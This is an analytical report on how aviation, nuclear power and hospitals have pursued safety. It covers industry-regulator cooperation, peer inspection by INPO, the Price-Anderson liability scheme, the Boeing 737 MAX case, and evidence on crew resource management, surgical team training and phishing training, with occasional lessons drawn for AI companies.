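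CAST's original goal was to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80% by 2007. The FAA reports that the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and attributes this to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Worldwide, Barnett and Reig Torra's figures imply that the risk fell by about 66% between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. The periods and measures differ, and some of CAST's remedies may have spread abroad, but it seems likely that American flying would have become much safer even without CAST.

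A close relationship between regulator and industry can also weaken oversight, and an excellent safety record does not show that the regulator is doing its job well. Crandall and Winston argued in *Airlines are Safer than Ever* (2008) that flights on American airlines had never been safer, while the chairman of the House Transportation Committee was complaining of a "cozy relationship" between the FAA and the airlines.

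*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that groups of companies working together were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. It draws four lessons for AI companies from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. Such evidence can show that a voluntary group did useful work, but not how many accidents there would have been without it.

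CAST had several advantages that another voluntary group might lack. One was that its members included the regulator, the FAA, which could put pressure on airlines that did nothing. CAST's measures are voluntary, but an FAA inspector can put an airline under closer surveillance if it has not considered a risk that CAST identified.

Companies also expect confidentiality. In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA proposed to keep secret the safety information that companies share with a new body combining CAST and similar teams. It argued that companies would otherwise be reluctant to share. The protection would not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. But it would cover whether a particular company had adopted a recommended measure, so passengers could not find out which airlines had ignored the advice.

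The FAA has another reason to rely on voluntary agreements, which is that safety rules become harder to justify as flying becomes safer. American regulators have to show that a rule's benefits justify its cost, and in aviation they do so mainly by pointing to past deaths that the rule could have prevented. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, each life saved counts as a benefit of about $6.4 million. With fewer deaths to count, even a small change across the whole industry is hard to justify, but a voluntary group can still act on a near miss.

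### Safety management systems

A safety management system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, assessing the risk, reducing it and checking that the changes worked. An airline applying one to de-icing would examine the work at every airport it serves, from staff training to fluid suppliers. It would then set procedures for different conditions, retrain staff regularly, inspect its suppliers and track mistakes.

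In 2015 the FAA required every scheduled US airline to have a safety management system by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline. The rule is meant to produce some of the habits of a safety culture. Each airline must make a named executive accountable for safety and let employees raise concerns confidentially.

The requirement cannot explain the 83% fall in risk, which was over by 2008, ten years before the deadline. Some airlines may have worked this way before they had to. The FAA was slower to centralise its own safety management, creating a single office in a more recent reorganisation for work that five separate parts of the agency had done before.

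Airlines that pass IATA's operational safety audit have fewer accidents. In 2025 they had 0.98 per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Good management may explain only part of this gap, because the airlines outside the audit programme fly mainly turboprops, which have more accidents anyway. Airlines that are already safer may also find it easier to pass the audit.

### How Überlingen and Milan changed air traffic control

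Two accidents persuaded European air traffic services that they needed more than good training, well-designed control rooms, clear procedures and a safety management system. In October 2001, an airliner taking off in fog from Milan's Linate airport hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway. The following July, two aircraft collided in the air near Überlingen in southern Germany. German investigators found that a single controller had been handling the traffic while his colleague rested, and that managers had tolerated this practice on night shifts for years.

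*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), an article from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports the industry's conclusion that a safety management system contained the knowledge and procedures, but a safety culture motivated people to use them well. EUROCONTROL worked with two British universities on a questionnaire, tried it at four air traffic services and began to use it more widely in 2005. By 2024, 33 European states had used it, most of them more than once.

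The questionnaire has 48 questions on subjects such as management commitment, the reporting of mistakes, and staffing and equipment. Assessors then hold confidential workshops with staff to find out the reasons for their answers. For example, if many people give a neutral answer, a workshop can help assessors tell whether they are unsure, think the question is irrelevant to their job, or prefer not to say.

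There is little evidence on whether this prevented accidents. The article reports that aircraft registered in the European Union had gone seven years without a major accident in commercial air transport. But it credits technology, maintenance, safety management and teamwork as well as culture, and EUROCONTROL helped to create the questionnaire. Most of the long-run improvement came before anyone in European aviation surveyed culture. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk of death fell by 73% between 1968–1977 and 1988–1997.

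Airlines and air traffic services could have had good habits before anyone measured them. Nobody can say what percentage of the improvement was due to culture, and the question may not have a sensible answer, because culture mostly worked through the other measures. For example, an alarm prevents more crashes if pilots report its faults, and an investigation is more useful if witnesses are honest. Still, the evidence that specific devices made flying safer is stronger than the evidence for culture as a separate cause.

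### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed through most of these safeguards and still crashed twice. Barkett and colleagues trace the crashes back to competition with Airbus, which had announced a new version of its A320. Boeing chose to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft because that was faster and cheaper. Regulators could also approve the modified plane as a variant of the existing 737, so airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

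The new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system, meant only for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, which measured the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing assessed each change and judged it acceptable, but if the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

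The FAA did not stop this. Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did much of the safety analysis and certification work that it was supposed to oversee. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers who raised concerns about certification.

Airlines began flying the plane in 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots could not override it. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Accident investigations routinely take more than a year, so even a good investigation of the first crash was unlikely to be finished before the second, five months later.

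The crashes also show the danger of judging a country's safety culture by its accident record. Barnett and Reig Torra's top two groups of countries had only 153 passenger deaths between 2018 and 2022, so both crashes must count towards the bottom group. Yet the dangerous software came from an American company, and an American regulator had approved it.

Barkett and colleagues see the case as normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. On this account, nobody needs to have acted in bad faith. The US Justice Department, however, charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading it about MCAS. A better culture might help well-meaning engineers notice that they are drifting from safe practice, but people who deliberately mislead a regulator need someone to check their work. Some of the danger also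 came from the engineering, and a rule against letting one sensor control such a powerful function could have removed that danger whatever the culture was like.

Five years later, in February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened on Congress's orders reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety culture. It also found that employees who did certification work for the FAA could still face retaliation from the company.

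### What the law did about Boeing

The criminal case began in January 2021, when the Justice Department charged Boeing but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and kept certain promises for three years. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement.

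The accounts differ on what Boeing had promised. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) describes steps to comply with anti-fraud laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for the victims' families, describes promises to make manufacturing safer. If the lawyer is right, the blowout is good evidence that the threat of prosecution had failed to change how Boeing built its planes. But if the agreement was mainly about fraud, it may never have affected manufacturing.

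Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal included a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The families' share comes to about $1.3 million for each person killed, and about 40% of the total goes to Boeing's own programmes.

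O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. On 31 March 2026 an appeals court rejected the families' attempt to revive the case, so the company avoided a criminal conviction.

Civil claims have continued separately. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that the family of a former United Nations executive was preparing to ask a third federal jury in Illinois for damages over the Ethiopian crash. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court reversed a decision that had let investors sue as a group over claims that Boeing concealed safety problems.

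## What changed in nuclear power after Three Mile Island?

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, cutting off water to the equipment that removed heat from one of its reactors. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because their instruments were misleading, the operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

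The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had come close to the same accident 18 months earlier. Its shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost identically, with a loss of water and a relief valve that stayed open. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then warned colleagues that operators needed clear instructions about emergency cooling. The company had not sent any by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

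The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island told the industry to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". It criticised both the operators' training and the failure to pass on the warning. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the Commission found that the owner's course for control room operators met the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow". Derivan argues that the operators did what their training had taught them. If so, the course taught the wrong things, and repeating it would not have helped.

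The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to fine the owner $155,000, which was the most the law allowed but tiny compared with the loss of the reactor. The President's Commission doubted that rules alone would be enough, since a plant could comply with all of them and still be unsafe. It recommended that the industry also set and enforce its own standards. The same year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

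### How INPO inspects its own members

Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. The members pay for most of its annual budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board, so the companies that INPO inspects also govern it. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from members for 18 to 24 months. For 2025 it expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped write.

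INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A full review by 18 to 25 experts alternates with a visit by a smaller team, whose size depends on how well the plant has performed. The inspectors watch operators handle a simulated emergency, observe work around the plant, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. Between visits, INPO staff check each plant's data for early signs of decline.

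The team scores the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and tells the company's chief executive the result at a closing meeting. INPO does not publish the scores. It argues that employees speak more frankly when they know its reports will stay within the industry.

Inspectors who run similar plants are probably harder to fool than outsiders, because they know which shortcuts are tempting. But they may also be lenient, because colleagues from other companies will soon inspect their plants in turn. INPO guards against this with a permanent staff and the threat of consequences.

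If a company ignores findings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), INPO can take the matter to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) stated that INPO had never needed to suspend anyone, but that a suspended company would find it harder to get insurance. That threat is serious because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, currently offers it. That insurer reads INPO's evaluations, and the results affect what its members pay.

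INPO also evaluates training programmes. A separate board decides every six years whether to renew each programme's accreditation, and at least three members of each of the board's five-member panels come from outside the utilities. The panel can put a weak programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a programme meets the NRC's training rule, but it also observes the accreditation process and inspects plants itself.

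### Who pays after a nuclear accident?

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because the risk of enormous damages was discouraging private companies from building reactors. The act limits the industry's liability and ensures that some money is available for victims. In 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. The table uses figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and its national report.

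| Source of money for the public | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own insurance | $500 million per site | Private insurers, for an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025 |
| Retrospective payments | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident at any one of them |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that damages may exceed the first two sources | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million in total | The same owners |
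| Damages above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Congress decides whether to provide more |

Victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, so up to the limit the act works much like strict liability. It also directs all claims to the plant's operator, so victims need not work out whether a supplier or builder was to blame.

The retrospective payments give each company a financial reason to worry about other companies' plants. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion is divided equally among all large reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025), or $100 million each. A company with 20 reactors on the other side of the country would owe $2 billion for an accident it had nothing to do with. Proposals for mutual liability among AI companies would copy this feature.

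The amounts have grown. In the mid-2000s, each reactor's owner could owe at most $100.6 million, and the industry-wide limit was about $10.7 billion, according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*.

But the act also weakens a company's incentive to look after its own plant, because after an accident the careless owner pays no more per reactor than the careful ones. If the damage came to $50 billion, a company that owned only the failed reactor would owe the public at most $166 million beyond its insurance. The whole industry would pay about $16.3 billion, and the other $33.7 billion would fall on taxpayers or the victims unless Congress found another source. The company would also lose its reactor, which may well deter a small owner more than the liability would.

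The industry has little experience with the retrospective payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so other owners did not have to contribute. Owners also had a broader reason to support INPO, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. This fear and the shared liability both encourage companies to police each other, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

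### The record since 1980

American plants now run far more reliably than they did at the time of the accident. The capability factor in the table is the percentage of a plant's maximum output that it was able to produce over a year. The figures come from INPO's reports and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020).

| Measure | Around 1980 | 2000 | Recent years |
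|---|---|---|---|
| Median capability factor | 62.7% | 91.1% | Above 93% (2024) |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor in a year | Median of 7.3 | Median of 0 | None at most plants (2018) |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Not given | About a seventh of its 1980s level (2018), and near its record low in 2024 |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | Not given | About a seventh of its 1980s level (2018), and near its record low in 2024 |

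Most of the improvement in reliability came before 2000, and there has been less room to improve since. INPO reported that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

Both sources have a reason to make the industry look good, because INPO is describing its own members and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) lobbies for the industry. But it would be hard for a plant to hide an emergency shutdown, since the NRC follows up every unplanned one. The bigger problem is that these figures measure everyday reliability rather than the risk of a meltdown, which is what the public fears.

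No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record alone cannot show that the risk is tiny. If about 95 reactors ran for 45 years, they accumulated roughly 4,300 reactor-years without a meltdown. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that is compatible with a true rate as high as one meltdown in 1,400 reactor-years, or about one every 15 years for 95 reactors.

The Nuclear Energy Institute used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk models and found that more reliable equipment and fewer disruptions had cut the estimated risk of reactor core damage by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants. This is useful evidence that small improvements add up, but the models cover only the dangers their designers thought to include.

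### What else could explain the improvement?

Federal regulation is the most obvious alternative to INPO as an explanation for the changes at nuclear plants. After the accident the NRC paid much more attention to the training of plant staff and the effects of shift work, and it began to require insurance for cleaning up a site. In 2000 it introduced its current oversight process, under which plants that perform badly receive more inspections. INPO and the tougher regulation both followed the accident and covered every plant, so nobody can compare plants that had INPO with similar plants that had only the NRC.

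Better equipment must also explain part of the improvement. INPO acknowledged in 2007 that companies had improved their results by replacing steam generators, whose tubes had often leaked or burst in the 1980s. This is difficult to separate from INPO's influence, though, because its inspectors push companies to maintain and replace equipment.

Failures of the main electrical generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams in 2004, and by 2007 the problem had stopped getting worse. INPO later ended the visits because performance had improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 when new generator problems appeared. The visits may well have helped, but an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. With no unvisited plants to compare against, it is impossible to know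 how much difference the visits made.

The industry has also consolidated. INPO had 27 members in 2007 and 22 in 2025. A company with many reactors can employ specialists that a single plant could not afford, and can copy good practice from one site to another. Closures could also have improved the average if the worst plants shut first. NEI found that including or excluding closed plants made little difference for the period since 2000, but most of the gains in reliability came earlier.

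Profit may be a stronger explanation. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is idle. Two idle days cost more than a typical site's annual liability premium, so even an owner with no interest in safety would want reliable pumps and competent operators.

NEI argues that a well-run plant is both safe and efficient. This is often true, since preventing an emergency shutdown saves money and avoids putting the reactor under stress. The earlier survey of American plants also linked better safety scores to fewer shutdowns. But when the safe choice is to shut down, profit gives the plant a reason to keep running. The average refuelling outage, when a plant shuts down to replace fuel and make repairs, is about a third as long as it was in the 1990s. That could reflect better planning or hurried maintenance, and a high capability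 factor does not distinguish between them.

INPO probably deserves some credit for the improvement, because it gave plants a way to learn from each other's failures that they had lacked in 1979. The figures cannot isolate its contribution, and they would probably have improved somewhat without it.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. A few months earlier, the plant's owner had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run past the date by which NRC staff wanted it inspected.

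Davis-Besse was the same plant where a near-accident in 1977 had led to the warning that never reached Three Mile Island. By 2002 the industry had a good system for sharing warnings, but Davis-Besse had failed to act on signs of trouble in its own reactor. The corrosion had developed over several years and INPO visited plants about every two years, so an INPO team had probably been there at least once during that time.

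The lining held, and nobody outside the plant was hurt. The Price-Anderson Act therefore did not apply, because it covers only damage to the public, no matter how close a plant comes to disaster. The owner lost money while the reactor was shut, but the other companies in the pool owed nothing.

INPO told every American plant to discuss the case with its managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for nuclear safety periodically, and to find the cause of any abnormal condition that nobody could readily explain. The NRC changed its inspections so that inspectors who find a fault now also record whether a weakness in safety culture was a significant cause. If the same weakness keeps appearing for 18 months, the NRC may ask the company to assess its own culture. The NRC expects plants with the most serious problems to bring in an outside assessor, and then does its own evaluation.

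The Fukushima accident exposed a different limitation, this time in peer review. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators had already set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body modelled partly on INPO. Reviewers from other plants can spot a company that falls below the industry's standards, but they are less likely to notice a danger that the whole industry has underestimated.

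A year after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every US plant to prepare for natural disasters more severe than its designers had planned for, including ones that affect several reactors at once. The industry proposed much of the detailed guidance, and the NRC endorsed it. The requirements became a permanent rule in 2019. In 2024, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, published a new standard on resilience to external threats such as extreme weather.

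### Oversight in 2026

Congress and the president now want the NRC to work faster and more cheaply. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, requires the agency to remove duplication from its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 requires it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC is reviewing its whole oversight process for reactors.

The industry has proposed dropping one of the performance indicators that the NRC uses to decide how closely to watch a plant. The indicator counts unplanned shutdowns "with complications", meaning that something else went wrong as the reactor shut down. In NEI's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argues that it is redundant because another indicator already counts every unplanned shutdown and inspectors follow up each one. Riti adds that its threshold has no measured connection to the risk of core damage, and that companies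 often cannot tell which events to count. Four of the eight questions they had sent the NRC about its indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

These are reasonable objections, and the NRC would still inspect the plants. But the remaining indicator counts a routine shutdown the same as a dangerous one, so someone comparing plants would have to read the inspection reports to learn which ones had dangerous shutdowns. INPO keeps its scores secret, so the NRC's indicators are among the few figures outsiders can use. NEI itself relied on them in 2020 to show how much the industry had improved.

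INPO wants to halve the number of events that could lead to something more serious between 2021 and 2030. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later, in Gallier's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive said that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders cannot check them without the plants' data.

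Place also told Gallier that the executive orders had not changed INPO's direction or its relationship with the NRC. He was more concerned that plans to build new reactors and get more power from old ones could distract managers. New companies are entering the industry, and some are seeking approval for their first reactors from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. INPO has not decided what part it will play in those projects. Some developers are wary of sharing information that could reveal their designs to competitors, so INPO is drafting confidentiality agreements to be able to talk to them.

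## Does retraining staff prevent accidents?

Retraining staff probably prevents some accidents, but there is much stronger evidence that it changes what people know and believe than that it reduces harm. How well it works depends a lot on what the training consists of.

Some retraining is practice for rare emergencies. An airline pilot may never lose an engine on take-off, so pilots regularly rehearse it in a simulator. Teamwork training teaches people who already know their own jobs to share information and question each other's decisions. Organisations also give instruction after an incident, such as a briefing, an online course or a memo telling staff what not to do.

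These kinds of training address different causes of failure. Practice helps if people lose skills they seldom use. Teamwork training helps if somebody noticed the problem but did not get through to the person in charge. Instruction after an incident helps only if the people involved did not already know what they should have done, and they often did know.

Practice also has to cover the emergencies that staff will face. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made the accident worse. The 737 MAX appealed to airlines partly because pilots could skip expensive simulator sessions. Such accidents are so rare that researchers can hardly measure whether practice prevents them, but instructors can at least see whether a crew copes in a simulator.

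### Crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) is the best-known form of teamwork training. Flight Safety Australia's *Red alert* (2006) traces it to a 1979 NASA conference on research into airline crashes. The research found that more than 60 accidents to American jet transports between 1968 and 1976 involved failures in areas such as decision-making and leadership.

Suppose a captain is absorbed in a faulty warning light while the fuel runs low. The first officer notices but only hints at it, because junior pilots are not expected to correct captains, and the captain misses the hint. More flying lessons would not help, since both pilots already know the danger of running out of fuel. Crew resource management (CRM) training teaches the first officer to say plainly what is wrong, and the captain to ask for information and listen to it.

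The US Navy adopted crew resource management (CRM) in the late 1980s. Its version covers seven skills: decision-making, adaptability, awareness of the situation, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Every naval aviator takes classroom training once a year, and a CRM instructor also assesses them flying an aircraft or a simulator.

Researchers usually judge such training on a four-level scale published by D. L. Kirkpatrick in 1976. The levels are whether people liked the training, what they learned (including changes in attitude), whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results, such as fewer accidents.

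The evidence that trainees like crew resource management (CRM) training is stronger than the evidence that it changes their behaviour or makes anyone safer. Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM in aviation in *Team training in the skies* (2001). Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended. But many evaluations did not measure every level of outcome, from trainees' reactions to safety, so the reviewers concluded that nobody could determine CRM's true impact. A 2006 update, *Does crew resource management training work?*, examined 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish whether it had made anyone safer.

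In *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) examined the Navy's training at three of the four levels. In about 83% of 51,570 survey responses from 2000 to 2008, aviators agreed that CRM was helping performance and safety. About 85% of answers across all the survey's questions were just as favourable, so aviators didn't rate CRM unusually highly. Tests and questionnaires given to smaller groups showed that aviators generally knew the material and agreed with it. Even after the training, though, they still tended to think that they performed as well in an emergency as in normal flight, while recognising that other people did not.

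The researchers then looked at 238 serious accidents involving the Navy's fighters and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. They found that the accident rate varied from year to year by no more than chance would produce. They saw this as a lack of evidence that CRM was reducing accidents.

The level accident rate is also only weak evidence that CRM failed. Every aviator took the training throughout those 11 years, and the course changed little after 1999. The rate could have stayed level because CRM did nothing, or because it had already prevented as many accidents as it was going to. Without a group of aviators who had no training, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Wars and new aircraft also changed what the pilots were doing.

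More worryingly, 69% of the accidents involved at least one failure of the kind CRM is meant to prevent, compared with 56% in an earlier study of accidents from 1990 to 1996. The increase could mean that the training was not working, that other causes had become rarer, or that investigators had become better at recognising poor teamwork.

O'Connor and colleagues also summarise earlier reviews and a 2008 meta-analysis, which all found that CRM improves attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. A review of 27 military studies concluded that it also reduces accidents, but reviews covering several industries found too little evidence to tell whether it does. Two of the studies found that pilots' enthusiasm for CRM faded over time, in one case even when they repeated the training.

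### Surgical teams in American veterans' hospitals

An effect on deaths should be easier to detect in surgery than in aviation, because far more patients die after operations than passengers die in crashes. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, adapted crew resource management (CRM) for its surgical teams and began introducing it nationally in 2006.

After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could take the course together. They learned to challenge each other about risks, to use a checklist to discuss each patient before operating, and to review afterwards what had gone well or badly. Coaches then telephoned each team four times over the next year to ask about its progress.

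In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had started the programme with 34 that had not. They counted deaths from any cause within 30 days of 182,409 operations between 2006 and 2008.

| | Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | Fall in the death rate |
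|---|---|---|---|
| 74 hospitals with the training | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 hospitals without it | 15 | 14 | 7% (could be chance) |

Both groups ended at 14, so the hospitals with the training improved more but did not end up safer than the others. The hospitals with the training had started with a higher death rate, which might have fallen anyway. The researchers therefore compared hospitals that had similar death rates and other characteristics at the start. Death rates still fell about 50% more in the hospitals with the training, with a margin of error from 10% more to roughly double.

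Regional directors ranked their preferred start dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the order was not random and the early starters may have been better managed or keener to improve. Matching hospitals on their records cannot fully correct for that. All the researchers worked for the Veterans Health Administration, most of them at the centre responsible for the programme, but other staff, who did not know what the study was testing, had collected the data on deaths.

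Each extra quarter of training and follow-up was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. We would expect this if the programme worked, but death rates would also have fallen the longer hospitals were in the programme if surgery was getting safer everywhere during those years.

Even if the programme did save lives, the course may not have been the only reason. Hospitals also had to hold the discussions before and after surgery, and staff said these had revealed that a patient was taking blood thinners, or that the team needed extra equipment. A hospital might get much of the benefit by requiring only the discussions, although nurses who have not practised challenging a surgeon may say less in them.

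Later evidence is less encouraging. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, found only three studies that measured deaths, including the one from the veterans' hospitals. At one hospital, the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after the training began, but rose to 1.5% a year later. In the third study, a randomised trial, deaths fell both with and without the training, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The reviewers attributed the lack of a significant difference to flaws in the trial, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. But because deaths also fell without the training, a hospital that only compared its own figures before and after a course could easily credit the course with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

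### Why hospitals rank training as a weak remedy

When something goes wrong in an American hospital, the staff who review it often use a ranking called the action hierarchy to choose remedies. The Department of Veterans Affairs' patient safety centre, which was also responsible for the surgical training, developed the ranking. Strong actions change the equipment or the building to make the mistake difficult or impossible. Checklists, better software and extra staff count as intermediate actions. Training counts as a weak action, along with warnings and new policies.

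The ranking places remedies lower the more they rely on people to remember something and act on it. Training has to be repeated for every new nurse and remembered each time a tired nurse picks up a syringe, while a physical change only has to be installed once. Simulator practice with regular refreshers counts as an intermediate action, so the low rank for training applies mainly to lectures and memos.

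For example, a nurse on a night shift might connect a bag of liquid food to a patient's IV line instead of the feeding tube. The hospital could respond in three ways.

| Response | What it relies on next time | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An email reminding nurses to check the tubes | Each nurse remembers the email while connecting a tube | The nurse already knew the rule and was distracted; new staff never saw the email |
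| A checklist that tells nurses to follow the tube back to the patient before connecting it | Each nurse makes the check every time | On a busy night, nurses tick the box without looking |
| Feeding tubes with connectors that do not fit tubes into veins | The hospital stocks the right equipment | Someone finds an adapter, or a ward runs out and uses old stock |

The email is the cheapest and quickest response, and it lets managers say they have acted. It also implies that the nurse was the problem, when the latent condition was that the two tubes fitted together.

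Checklists fall somewhere in between, and their results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the World Health Organization's checklist for surgery. In an American study of 6,935 operations, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but neither deaths nor infections after most other kinds of surgery changed significantly. Staff also received team training and coaching, so the checklist may not have caused the improvement alone. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, which could have been due to chance.

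The ranking is a good reason not to respond to every accident by retraining staff, but it doesn't make training useless. Engineers can only design out mistakes they have thought of, and someone still has to cope with the ones they missed.

### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Some of the best evidence on workplace training comes from research on phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful link. AI makes phishing easier, since a language model can write a convincing personal message at almost no cost.

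Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a study of this method among 19,789 employees of a large California health system over eight monthly tests in 2023. The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message. Some training pages gave general advice and others explained the email that had just fooled the employee. Some also included interactive questions.

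The table covers six of the ten emails and gives the share of recipients who clicked on each. The last column is a simple average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the fake email | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
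| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Across all ten emails, the training lowered the average click rate from about 13.8% to about 12.1%, preventing roughly one click in eight. If 1,000 people received a typical email from the trial, about 138 would click without the training and about 120 would click with it, and a criminal may need only one employee to click.

The choice of email affected clicks far more than the training did. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90% and might wrongly credit its training. This may be why several earlier studies without an untrained group reported good results.

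Few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training less than 24% of the time. Those who completed an interactive page were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Employees also had to take an online security course every year, and those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. This part of the study was not a randomised experiment, and it would have missed any lasting benefit that everyone gained from taking the course the first time. Such a benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months of a course, and in one study within a month.

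An earlier trial at a large company, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had an even worse result. Half of the employees who clicked on a phishing email saw a training page. In that group, 801 people went on to click on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. The paper suggests that this kind of training might even make people more vulnerable to phishing.

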